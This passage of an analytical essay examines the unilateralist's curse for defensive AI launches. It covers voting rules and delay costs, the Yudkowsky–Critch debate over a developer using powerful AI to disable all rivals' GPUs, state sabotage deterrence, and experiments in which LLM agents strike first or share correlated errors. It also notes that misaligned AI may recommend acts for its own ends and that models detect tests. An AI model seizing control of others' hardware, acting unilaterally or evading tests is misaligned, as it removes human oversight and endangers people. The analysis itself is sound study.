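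The same reasoning applies to five companies that must all approve a launch. If half of all proposals are good, a company does best to object only when its estimate is below about −1.14, assuming the others do the same. The group then approves 92% of beneficial defenses, up from 42%, but also about 5% of harmful ones, up from 0.01%. Strategic voting would remove most of the spoiler problem, but also most of the protection that unanimity seemed to offer. Majority voting still does slightly better. It also gives companies no reason to vote against their own estimates, because a vote matters only when the other four are split two to two, and an even split gives no evidence either way.

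Unanimity does much worse when the evidence is crude. When fifteen companies each have evidence that is only favorable or unfavorable, and is right 75% of the time, strategic voting under unanimity blocks 43% of beneficial defenses and approves 18% of harmful ones. Adding companies does not eliminate these errors. Di Tillio and colleagues show that such errors do not always persist under unanimity. When the errors in the evidence are normally distributed, unanimity becomes accurate in very large groups, for the same reason that lone action with the right threshold does.

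Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that requiring unanimity seems to encourage discussion less than its defenders think. Some people defend the rule because they believe it forces a group to talk.

### How much delay a vote is worth

Bostrom and colleagues leave out the time that a vote takes. The calculation below is an illustration of how much that omission could matter, and its inputs are assumptions. Suppose that five companies can either act alone immediately or hold a majority vote, and that waiting for the vote destroys a share c of the benefit of a good launch. A bad launch does the same harm whenever it happens. If half of all proposed defenses are good, the average gains are:

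Lone action: 0.5 × 0.9999 − 0.5 × 0.5784 = 0.211

Majority vote: 0.5 × 0.9690 × (1 − c) − 0.5 × 0.0310

Acting at once and waiting for a vote are equally good when 1 − c = (0.9999 − 0.5784 + 0.0310) / 0.9690 = 0.467, or c ≈ 53%. The vote is better if the delay destroys less than about 53% of the benefit.

If 80% of proposals are good, acting alone gains 0.8 × 0.9999 − 0.2 × 0.5784 = 0.684. The vote gains 0.8 × 0.9690 × (1 − c) − 0.2 × 0.0310, so the break-even value of c is only about 11%. It is this low because the vote has fewer bad launches to prevent and delays more good ones. The next table gives the break-even value for other cases, including one in which eleven of twenty companies must approve.

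| Share of proposals that are good | Break-even loss from delay, five companies | Break-even loss from delay, twenty companies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 97% |
| 60% | 34% | 65% |
| 70% | 21% | 41% |
| 80% | 11% | 24% |
| 90% | 3% | 11% |

With twenty companies, a vote is worth a much longer wait, because if each could act alone, at least one would launch nearly every bad proposal. The quality of the proposals matters just as much, but defensive AI has no track record from which to estimate it. A company that believes most defenses are good will think votes are a waste of time, so the companies most likely to launch a bad defense will be the least willing to wait.

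These limits assume that companies acting alone do so naively. Voting would have less advantage over companies that used the corrected threshold. With five companies and even odds, they would launch a harmful defense 8% of the time and a beneficial one 95% of the time, with no delay. A majority vote would then be worth waiting for only if the delay destroyed less than about 7% of the benefit, or about 2% if 80% of proposals were good. Much of the case for voting on urgent defenses therefore rests on the expectation that companies will not correct their estimates properly, as the bidding experiment suggests.

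A smaller quorum may be a good compromise. Suppose that waiting for two approvals out of five reduces the benefit by 10%. If half of proposals are good, it is worth waiting for a third approval until the total loss reaches about 23%. If 80% are good, the limit is about 11%, so the third approval would have to arrive almost immediately after the second.

A group can also end a vote early, once the leading side is sufficiently unlikely to lose. Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026) design such a rule in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* and test it on past referendums from Polkadot, a blockchain network whose members vote on proposals over 28 days. With a 2% tolerance for error, the rule would have decided the median referendum on day 11, after about 60% of the eventual voters had taken part. It changed the outcome of fewer than 2% of referendums. Removing the last percentage point of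 error would have used up all the time saved. Eleven days is far too long against a worm that takes over half a network in five days, but a group of companies could apply the same principle over hours.

### What the calculation leaves out

Harmful launches may do irreversible damage. If they do three times as much harm as the calculation assumes but look no worse beforehand, the break-even loss rises from 11% to 39% when 80% of proposals are good. People can miss such dangers. Armstrong gives the example of researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. They relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, which suit ordinary research but not research with a small chance of causing a pandemic. Waiting can also lead to irreversible damage, for instance if an attack destroys a hospital's records while the companies are voting.

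When a threat is growing, the harm from delay is hard to judge because the early hours of waiting do much less damage than the later ones. Suppose an attack doubles in size every day and a defense can save only machines the attack has not yet reached. If the companies notice the attack when it has reached 1% of vulnerable machines, delay destroys 11% of the benefit in about three and a half days and 53% in almost six. If they notice it at 10%, those times fall to one day and two and a half days. If the attack doubles every hour, the same numbers apply in hours instead of days. Earlier detection would therefore leave more time for a vote. A group should also be able to vote again, since the attack may grow enough by Thursday to justify a defense that would have done more harm than good on Monday.

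The voting figures also assume that companies make independent errors, which they will not if they consult similar AI models. If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.5, a five-company majority approves a harmful defense about 11% of the time instead of 3%. At even odds, the break-even loss falls from 53% to about 24%. Correlated errors also make agreement less convincing. *When Consensus Acquits* finds that when someone may have captured a court's judges, a unanimous verdict can be less trustworthy than one with a dissenter. The paper offers this as an interpretation of a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant whom every judge had voted to convict.

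A vote does little good if the companies that lose it launch anyway. If one of the five companies launches whenever its own estimate is above zero, and the other four respect the majority, the chance of a wrongful launch rises from 3% to 17%. The corrected threshold has the same weakness. Among twenty companies that use it, replacing one with a naive company raises the chance of a wrongful launch from about 5% to about 20%.

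Leaving an agreement is easier than forming one. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) points out that an agreement usually needs every party's signature to take effect, but most treaties and commercial contracts let any single party withdraw. The paper predicts that this will matter at least as much when software agents negotiate, because an agent can simply stop complying. Keeping a party in against its will takes outside enforcement, such as a court or a deposit that the party would lose by leaving. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor determined to launch regardless of the result should perhaps not get a vote. Excluding that actor would be fairer to the others and would give it a reason to cooperate, but it could still launch.

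## The dispute over one AI developer acting to stop all others

Some AI researchers have argued that a developer should be ready to use its AI to shut down every rival project, however everyone else votes. The argument applies when the developer has built a very powerful AI that it can control, and less careful rivals are months away from building AI that nobody can control. This kind of pivotal act is the extreme case of unsanctioned defense.

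### Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a pivotal act more broadly than this scenario suggests. His LessWrong entry describes it as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He requires a large difference because researchers could otherwise call almost any project pivotal by tracing some indirect benefit. He compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are fatal ones. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is welcome but not pivotal.

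Under this definition, the act need not be destructive or the work of a single company. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they have time to work out how to make AI safe.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues for acting alone. He expects an AI much smarter than people to kill everyone unless it is aligned, which for him means at least that some people survive. Restraint by the leading developers would only postpone this, because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, are widely available and researchers keep publishing better methods, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build such an AI. He estimates that two years after the first developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A careful developer that builds only a weak, safe AI does not prevent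 the disaster, since someone else will build a strong one. He concludes that the careful developer must use a strong AI to stop the others while there are still few of them.

His usual example is "burn all GPUs". He says he does not advocate this, and that it slightly overstates how powerful the act would have to be. But he thinks no weak act would work, and that every known pivotal act is politically unacceptable. The developer also could not practice by burning all GPUs repeatedly, because people would notice, and an AI that behaved well in safe tests might behave differently once it was powerful enough for the task.

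Yudkowsky would still accept an AI that could carry out the task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That makes sense only if extinction is otherwise almost certain, so much of the argument depends on his estimate of what happens if nobody acts.

The forum post *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* sets out the conditions under which a developer would have to strike first. Attack must be easier than defense, or a slightly smarter AI must be able to beat a better-equipped one. The weapon must also be cheap or easy to hide. Nuclear weapons, for example, are very hard to defend against, but they need scarce uranium, which has helped governments limit their spread. If these conditions do not hold, many aligned AIs could defend the world together. The post presents the conditions as likely to hold, because an attacker can choose whichever method is hardest to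 defend against. One reader objected that Russia could also choose how to attack Ukraine and still failed to crush it.

Owners can defend against a worm like the one in Toronto by patching their machines and dividing their networks. The argument for striking first is therefore much weaker for a company that wants to enter strangers' computers.

### Critch's objections to the intention

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, replied to arguments of this kind two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022), he breaks the case into three steps:

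1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps, though in the second he would say that "the world", rather than the group, allows the other projects to continue. He rejects the third because it assumes that the developer has to do everything itself. Well before it has AGI, a company will probably have built other things that surprise people. It could show these to influential outsiders with no stake in the company, who could then help regulate the technology.

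His other objections concern what happens while a company is still planning the act. The plan might involve hacking competitors, destroying their chips with tiny robots, turning the public against them with AI-generated media campaigns, or threatening to do any of these. The company would have to hire people who could tolerate this. Other organizations would stop trusting it, and as it grew, its staff would start to suspect colleagues who had doubts. Once the AI was ready, the staff would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could respond. Rivals would hear of the plan from departing employees, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to finish their own AI first.

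If Critch is right, a company can do damage even if it judges the act itself perfectly. The model of the curse leaves this out, because in that model a company does no harm until it launches.

Critch predicts these harms but offers no data. The forum post *Claim* describes a simple game that helps assess the prediction about racing. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both, the status quo is worth 0, and each would rather build the first safe AI than have the other build it. Suppose, for illustration, that building it first is worth 1, that having the other build it is worth 0.5, and that each attempt has a 60% chance of causing the catastrophe. A developer that raced alone could expect 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 = −0.2, so neither has a reason to start. The table shows what a developer can expect if it believes the other is racing.

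| If the other developer is racing | Join the race | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| The first safe AI stops all other projects | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| Both attempts go ahead | −0.72 | −0.40 |

Joining a race is better than staying out only if the winner can stop everyone else. In that case, fear that the other developer will race is enough to start a race that leaves both worse off than the status quo. This supports Critch, but the game also shows why Yudkowsky wants a pivotal act. If both developers race, the chance of catastrophe is 60% when the first success ends the race and 84% when both attempts go ahead.

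### Pivotal processes

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to stop runaway AI in an emergency by disabling hardware, for example with devices that emit electromagnetic pulses, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build them. His follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), describes a hypothetical "AI immune system" in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and what Critch calls a pivotal process if many states and companies each built and installed parts of it. He expects a process to be safer, because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier in some ways, because nobody has to fear a sudden takeover, though he does not claim that humanity will manage it.

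Yudkowsky replied in the comments, asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that vague plans only sound less frightening. Another commenter, who builds hardware and software systems, suspected that a pulse emitter would in practice be something like a missile, so a false alarm could mean firing one at another country.

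Several people also said that nobody had identified a process that would be enough to reach safety. The standard pivotal act has a clear end state, in which nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI. One commenter knew of no equally concrete proposal for reaching safety through many institutions, and argued that without one, the advantages of a process matter little. A commenter on Critch's first post said that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who favor pivotal acts aren't making a logical mistake but doubt that anyone can persuade global institutions in time.

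This is a fair criticism of the immune system, but it also applies to pivotal acts. Yudkowsky disowns his own example of one. In the discussion under Critch's post, a commenter referred to as Rob B offers a milder example, but nobody knows how to carry it out either. In it, AGI creates thousands of fast software copies of the best human thinkers, who watch AI projects worldwide and intervene only where necessary.

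Rob B's argument about delay is stronger. He distinguishes the chance that a project causes harm from the chance that harm follows it, whatever the cause. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the risk from faulty tests, but many more people suffered from the lack of testing. Extra approvals could likewise slow the most careful AI developer while careless ones carry on. He also worries that treating pivotal acts as shameful to discuss will mean nobody has thought one through if it turns out to be necessary.

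The participants still disagreed sharply. Rob B estimated that if anything saves the future, there is about a 2–5% chance it will be a pivotal process. Another commenter gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance.

Yudkowsky has since proposed a more concrete plan than any in that thread. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) calls for a treaty that would gather the specialized chips used for large AIs into a limited number of datacenters under international supervision. If a country built an unmonitored datacenter and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would destroy it with conventional weapons. His precedent is nuclear nonproliferation, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported despite their hostility. The plan fits Critch's description of a pivotal process because many governments would carry it out, but it depends on them agreeing in time.

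Yudkowsky also argues in the essay that unlawful violence would not work, because an attack on one company or executive leaves the others running. He may not have changed his mind, since this argument is about people with ordinary means, such as a man with a truck bomb, and an AI that could reach every chip in the world would not have this limitation. But he also says that people can live with force when it comes from a short list of known sources with rules they can learn. A company with a secret plan to disable its competitors would be the kind of source he says people rightly fear.

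### Developers who each think they are the careful one

The argument for a pivotal act applies to a developer whose AI is aligned, but a developer can act only on its belief that it is. Suppose that one in ten powerful AIs is safe and that developers' tests give the right answer 90% of the time. Out of 100 AIs, 9 of the 10 safe ones would pass, and so would 9 of the 90 unsafe ones. A developer whose AI passed would therefore have a 50% chance of having a safe one. If only one AI in a hundred were safe, the chance would be about 8%.

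When alignment is harder, a developer has more reason to stop its rivals but less reason to trust its own test results. If five developers each have an unsafe AI and test it independently, and each test has a 10% chance of wrongly finding the AI safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one developer will wrongly conclude that its AI is safe.

That does not settle whether a developer should act. If the act either succeeds or kills everyone, it is worthwhile when the chance that the AI is safe exceeds the chance that humanity would survive without the act. If the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, someone who puts that survival chance at 5% should act, and someone who puts it at 70% should not. The first developer to act might therefore be the one most optimistic about its own AI or the one most pessimistic about humanity's chances without the act. Too much optimism about the first or too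 much pessimism about the second makes the act look more valuable than it is, so the unilateralist's curse can arise from errors in either estimate.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites a much stricter standard. Before the first atomic test, when some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Germany had lost the war by the time of the test, so waiting would have done far less harm than Yudkowsky expects it to do with AI.

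Even on Yudkowsky's assumptions, a developer would usually have some time. He writes of rivals catching up in six months to two or three years, whereas a defender against a fast cyberattack may have hours. A few weeks of outside review would take only a small part of the developer's time, unless news of the review set off the race that Critch fears.

### Evidence that could identify a correct believer

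A developer's confidence is weak evidence that it is right, since an overconfident developer would be just as confident. Yudkowsky argues in his 2026 essay that the founders of and investors in today's AI companies "have been selected to be blind to difficulties". Someone who took the difficulties seriously would be less likely to start an AI company. Nobody has attempted a pivotal act, so there is no track record to judge by either.

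One commenter on Critch's second post thinks the developer could simply ask its AI, because an aligned AI would talk its owners out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one, so their original intentions hardly matter. But this assumes the AI is aligned, which is in doubt. A misaligned AI might recommend the act for reasons of its own. Alignment tests have a related weakness because, as Yudkowsky notes, the latest AIs can usually detect when they are being tested.

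Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is a costly signal, an action requiring a sacrifice that an insincere country would not make. They find that rivals would have trouble telling a restrained country from an aggressive one by a signal that only conveys information. Total dominance could be so valuable that an aggressive country would make the sacrifice, wait, and then strike. A country's intentions may also change once dominance is within reach.

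Costly signals would probably work even less well for identifying a developer that is right, because an overconfident developer also believes it is right and would make the same sacrifices just as readily.

A second test by outsiders would be more useful. In the example where one AI in ten is safe, an AI that passes one 90% reliable test has a 50% chance of being safe, and passing a second, independent test of the same reliability raises that to 90%. The outsiders should have no stake in the company and should use different methods. Otherwise, they could repeat the developer's mistake. The developer should also say beforehand which results would make it hold back. These steps would not fully answer Yudkowsky's worry that an AI may change as it becomes more powerful, but an overconfident developer would have a good chance of failing the outside test.

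### What companies have said

In 2022, Critch wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to support pivotal acts, which relieved him. A later forum post, *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, argued from the same observation that if no company plans to stop the others, aligning one AI will not prevent somebody else from building an unaligned one, and governments will have to regulate hardware and data.

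More recent statements are about gaining a lead. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that because AI can help build smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". They also quote OpenAI's Sam Altman on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. Neither man says in these remarks whether the leader may stop its rivals. But a rival government cannot easily tell whether a company would only stay ahead or would use its lead to shut others down, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to prepare for the worst.

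### Governments that threaten sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose any attempt by one country to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the United States tried, they argue, China would see the project by satellite and would not wait to learn whether it would end in American dominance or a loss of control. They expect states to deter such attempts by threatening to sabotage them, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM relies mainly on the threat to disable a project before it succeeds, rather than on retaliation.

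Sabotage could escalate in stages. A state might begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil a rival's training runs, as the Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. It could then openly attack a datacenter's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the datacenter or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying datacenters would not solve the problem, because construction could take three to five times as long and insiders could still do damage. To make mistakes less likely, they want states to explain in advance what would provoke each kind of attack, build datacenters far from cities, and allow inspections.

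In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation call the proposal's threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", according to Hendrycks and Khoja. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defense with aggression. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while the state threatening sabotage is trying to preserve a balance of power.

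Their reply is better on coercion than on unilateralism. A defensive motive may justify force, but it does not change how many parties made the decision. Under MAIM, a state can expect sabotage if any one rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. This is a unilateralist situation because the most alarmed government attacks first, perhaps on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that premature attacks are a danger, but they say that any race to superintelligence creates this danger and that inspections and clear warnings would reduce it. This seems right but incomplete. Sabotage can also start small and stop, unlike burning all GPUs, so a mistaken first step need not be a catastrophe.

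Other critics doubt that the threat would work, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Oscar Delaney question whether either superpower could gain a decisive lead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. They also report David Abecassis's objection that AI could go from automating its own research to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) at RAND propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient as another way to deter conflict.

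A private developer that planned a pivotal act could become a target too. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power, even though a private company owns the lab. A foreign government that learned of the plan might therefore treat it as an American bid for dominance and sabotage the developer and other American projects before the developer acted.

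## Experiments on groups in which one member can act alone

Groups can act too often for two reasons. Their members may want different things, so the member who wants the most action imposes it on the rest. Or they may all want the same thing but disagree about whether an action would achieve it, which is what causes the unilateralist's curse. Sharing information can often correct mistaken estimates, but a conflict of interests would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Most experiments test one cause or the other.

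### Games about cooling the planet

Some of the clearest experiments on lone action concern solar geoengineering, or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. It may be cheap enough for one country to set the temperature for all. The economist Martin Weitzman predicted that the country wanting the most cooling would set it, which he called free-driving.

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues tested this prediction with 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students played in teams of two, and the instructions never mentioned climate. In the main part of the experiment, groups of six teams played 15 rounds. Each team received 150 tokens per round and could buy units of "production" for 4 tokens each. Two teams wanted the group's total production to be 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. A team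 lost 10 tokens for every unit by which the total missed the team's target. Everyone knew everyone else's target, and the group's combined earnings were highest when the total was 6.

A team that wanted a total of 10 units gained 10 tokens from each extra unit and paid 4, so it had a reason to keep buying until the total reached 10. The total averaged 9.8, which is 63% above the best level for the group. The teams that wanted 10 bought 86% of the units. The six teams earned 82% of what they could have earned.

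In half of the sessions, teams could also spend tokens to cancel other teams' production. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but earnings fell to 34% of the maximum. The total was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, while it was zero or less in about 23% and at least 15 in about 16%. Teams wasted some tokens by working against each other, but they lost twice as much because they could not predict what the others would do. These losses shrank with practice but never disappeared. This suggests that relying on other companies to reverse a bad defensive launch is risky, since several companies changing the same hospital's machines could do more damage than the original mistake.

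*Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2024) repeated the game with 192 students at the University of Wyoming, who played in groups of three with new partners each round. The total averaged 10.01 units, again far above the best level of 6. The player who wanted 10 bought only 6.40 units on average and the other two bought the rest, so a group can overshoot even when the member who wants the most holds back somewhat.

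One version of the Wyoming game is closer to a defensive launch because the highest single choice set the outcome for everyone. The outcome averaged 9.48. The most eager player now chose 9.11 on average, because the others' choices no longer added to the total. The other players still spent tokens on production that usually did not affect the outcome.

Teams that want less action could also pay the keenest ones to hold back. *Governing Climate Geoengineering* (Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 264 students, including the 72 who had played the original Bologna game without cancellation. When any team could offer any other a binding payment for changing its production, total production in groups of six averaged 9.5, too close to the 9.8 without payments to show a clear effect. When only teams with lower targets could make offers, and had to choose them from a short menu,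 the total fell to 8.2 and groups earned about 88% of the maximum.

Even then, payments occurred only 28% of the time in groups of six, compared with 48% in pairs. Many offers would not have benefited both sides, and teams passed up some that would have. Ghidoni and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the shorter menu rather than to teams negotiating as blocs. Companies that want an agreement about defensive AI might therefore do better to settle on a few standard terms before an attack than to bargain freely during one.

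These games show how one keen actor can decide for a group, but the keen teams knew what each total would cost everyone and chose the one that suited them. The results are therefore most relevant to a security firm that wants publicity or customers from a launch. They are much weaker evidence about well-meaning companies that disagree only about whether a defense would work.

### Auctions and overoptimistic bidders

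Auction experiments test differing estimates more directly. In a common-value auction, the object is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows its exact value, so bidders face the winner's curse. Holt and Sherman's participants did not correct for it enough.

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, put results from several human experiments on a common scale, then ran similar auctions with five language models. They measured the average distance between actual bids and the theoretically best bids, as a percentage of the average best bid. When the winner pays her own bid and each bidder knows what the object is worth to her, human bids are off by about 25%. In common-value auctions, they are off by about 48%. The human figures are approximate because they are reconstructed from published averages.

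In the common-value auctions with AI bidders, the object was worth between 20 and 29, and each of three bidders saw an estimate that could be wrong by up to 20 in either direction. Four of the five models missed the best bid by 54% to 60%. GPT-5-mini, the only one that reasoned at length before bidding, missed by 30%. It missed by just 0.08% when it knew what the object was worth to it, so being very good at ordinary bidding was evidently not enough to handle uncertainty about a shared value. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and today's much stronger models may do better.

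The bidders in each auction were copies of the same model, but they received different estimates. Similarly, twenty companies that consult the same model about launching a defensive AI might still disagree if each gives it different data, and the company with the most misleading data could be the one to act.

### Votes in small groups

Voters in jury experiments also have differing estimates, but they share a goal. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave each member of a group private information about whether a defendant was guilty. Groups of three or six needed either a majority or a unanimous vote to convict, and some could discuss the case first.

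Under unanimity, many people voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory of strategic voting predicts. But the theory also predicts more wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, and Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer. They can explain both results with a model in which people tend to choose the better option but sometimes make errors. A single vote to acquit, even one cast by mistake, prevents a unanimous conviction, so errors can protect an innocent defendant.

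If companies behaved the same way, requiring unanimous approval would prevent more harmful launches than the theory of strategic voting implies, but stray objections would also block more good launches. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that juries behaved significantly differently when members voted in sequence rather than all at once, so a conference call on which companies announce their votes one by one might give different results from a simultaneous ballot.

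### Why security firms may behave differently

The Bologna students earned about 20 euros for a two-hour session. A team that pushed the total one unit further from another team's target reduced that team's earnings by about five cents. Nobody risked a lawsuit, a criminal charge or a patient's life. A security firm has more reason to be careful, and it has technical staff and lawyers who can stop a reckless plan. It may also have far more to gain, since a successful rescue could bring it customers for years. The experiments cannot show which influence would be stronger, so they give no useful estimate of how often real firms would launch.

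These experiments also provide little evidence about emergencies. The Bologna teams had a minute or two to discuss each choice, no attack was spreading while they talked, and the next round gave them another chance. A company facing a fast worm might have to make one decision that it had never practiced and could not reverse. Because waiting did no damage in these games, the results cannot show when acting alone is better than waiting for approval.

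Comparisons between versions of a game are more likely to carry over than the exact numbers. Small stakes don't obviously explain why the same kind of students do much worse when they can cancel each other's actions. Even so, professionals with established ways of contacting each other might avoid some of the confusion seen in the Bologna teams, which could not talk to one another.

### AI agents that can attack

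A company might leave a launch decision to an AI agent, or follow its advice so closely that the result is the same. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, studied agents in a game where each chose, every round, to attack or do nothing, and a single attack ended the game. An agent did best if it attacked alone and worst if it did nothing while another attacked. All of them did better if nobody attacked than if everyone did.

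Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each played 20 games of every version. With two agents, 65% of the games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first round. With three agents, 81.3% ended in an attack. If each agent's tendency to attack had stayed the same, adding a third agent would have raised the share to at most about 79%. Most of the increase could therefore come from having one more agent that might attack, as in the model of the curse. The agents' written reasoning also shifted toward striking first, so fear may have contributed.

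Public messages reduced the share of games that ended in an attack to 42.5%, even though agents could break their promises. When Chupilkin told the agents that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in an attack. A known final round removes the reason to cooperate that comes from expecting to deal with the others again. These agents had conflicting interests and knew the rules and the ranking of outcomes, so the game resembles a race between rivals more than a group of defenders who honestly disagree.

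### AI agents that approve or reject

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) comes closer to testing what happens when estimates differ. Li and Hai asked 28 language models to approve or reject 1,557 items with known answers, including factual claims, solutions to math problems and computer programs. They used the resulting 174,384 votes to work out how committees of three to nine agents would perform under every voting rule, from requiring one approval to requiring unanimity.

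Agents built on the same model made nearly the same errors. When Li and Hai put the same questions to one model several times, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, and the average across models and tasks was 0.84. Taking the majority answer from three responses by one model therefore helped very little. Among downloadable models from different families, the average correlation was still about 0.6.

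These correlations are between the underlying judgments rather than the yes-or-no votes, so they can be used directly in the model of the curse. With a correlation of 0.6, the chance that at least one of twenty companies launches a defense with a value of −1 is about 58%.

The evidence on how to reduce this overlap is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports more similar errors among models that share a developer or base architecture. After adjusting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear effect of belonging to the same family. Longer reasoning lowered the correlation on bad fact-checking items by 0.19 among eleven openly downloadable models. Among eight models offered through online services, the correlation on those items fell only from 0.90 to 0.84, which could be due to chance.

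A vote can add little when voters make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three agents that decide how questions on betting markets turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. A majority vote would have added about nine percentage points if their errors had been independent, but it added only one. The agents often made mistakes together because the evidence they found was incomplete or misleading. Defenders who all rely on the same early reports of an attack could also make mistakes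 together.

Li and Hai reduced the average loss from errors by about 16%, compared with majority voting, by choosing how many approvals each committee needed. More than four fifths of the improvement came from considering how good individual agents were and how harmful each kind of mistake was, and the rest came from allowing for shared errors. The best rule required more approvals when wrongly approving something was more harmful. This suggests that a defense that could stop ventilators should need more approvals than one that might only slow down office computers.

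### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to test the unilateralist's curse directly. A direct test would need a group whose members want the same result, have different estimates of how to achieve it, and can each act for everyone. The table shows which of these conditions each existing experiment meets.

| Experiment | Can one member act for everyone? | Do members want the same result? | Do their estimates differ? |
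|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering games | Yes | No | No |
| Common-value auctions | No, the winner bears the loss | No | Yes |
| Jury votes | No, though one can block under unanimity | Yes | Yes |
| AI attack games | Yes | No | No |
| AI approval votes | Only in later calculations | Yes | Yes |

The approval votes come closest to testing a group in which one member can act alone, since Li and Hai included a rule under which one approval was enough. But they applied the rule afterward, to votes that the agents had cast separately. The agents did not know that a single vote could decide the matter, so they had no reason to be more cautious. The results therefore cannot show whether agents would correct for the curse.

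In a direct test, researchers could give several agents separate, imperfect reports about the same defense and score them all on the outcome for everyone affected. Any agent could launch the defense immediately or call a vote while the attack spread. Researchers could vary the number of agents and the speed of the attack to see whether agents become more cautious in larger groups and when waiting is worthwhile. They could also compare groups of copies of one model with groups of different models. The experiments should be affordable, since Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o for under $400.

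## What happened when private actors defended the internet without permission

Several people have released software onto strangers' machines to protect those machines. The four best-known programs appeared between 2003 and 2017 and did not use AI. Much like the defensive AI in the opening example, each broke into vulnerable machines without permission and changed something to keep attackers out. The changes ranged from repairing the machine to destroying it.

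| Program | What it did to a machine | How an owner could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Welchia (2003) | Removed the Blaster worm and installed Microsoft's patch | Delete the program, which also had a built-in removal date |
| Linux.Wifatch (2015) | Removed other malware and shut off a remote login service | Restart the device |
| Hajime (from 2016) | Blocked four channels that attackers could use | Restart the device, until a 2018 update let Hajime survive restarts on the most commonly infected type |
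| BrickerBot (2017) | Overwrote the device's storage and cut its connection | Reinstall the device's software or replace the device |

### Welchia

Microsoft announced a serious flaw in Windows on July 16, 2003, and offered a patch. The Blaster worm began spreading through the flaw on August 11. Slides from NANOG, a group of network operators, record two-hour waits on Microsoft's support line and 40,000 customers helped. Blaster's author had programmed it to flood Microsoft's update site with traffic on August 16, so Microsoft removed the site's address from the internet's directory, a change to its own systems that needed nobody's permission.

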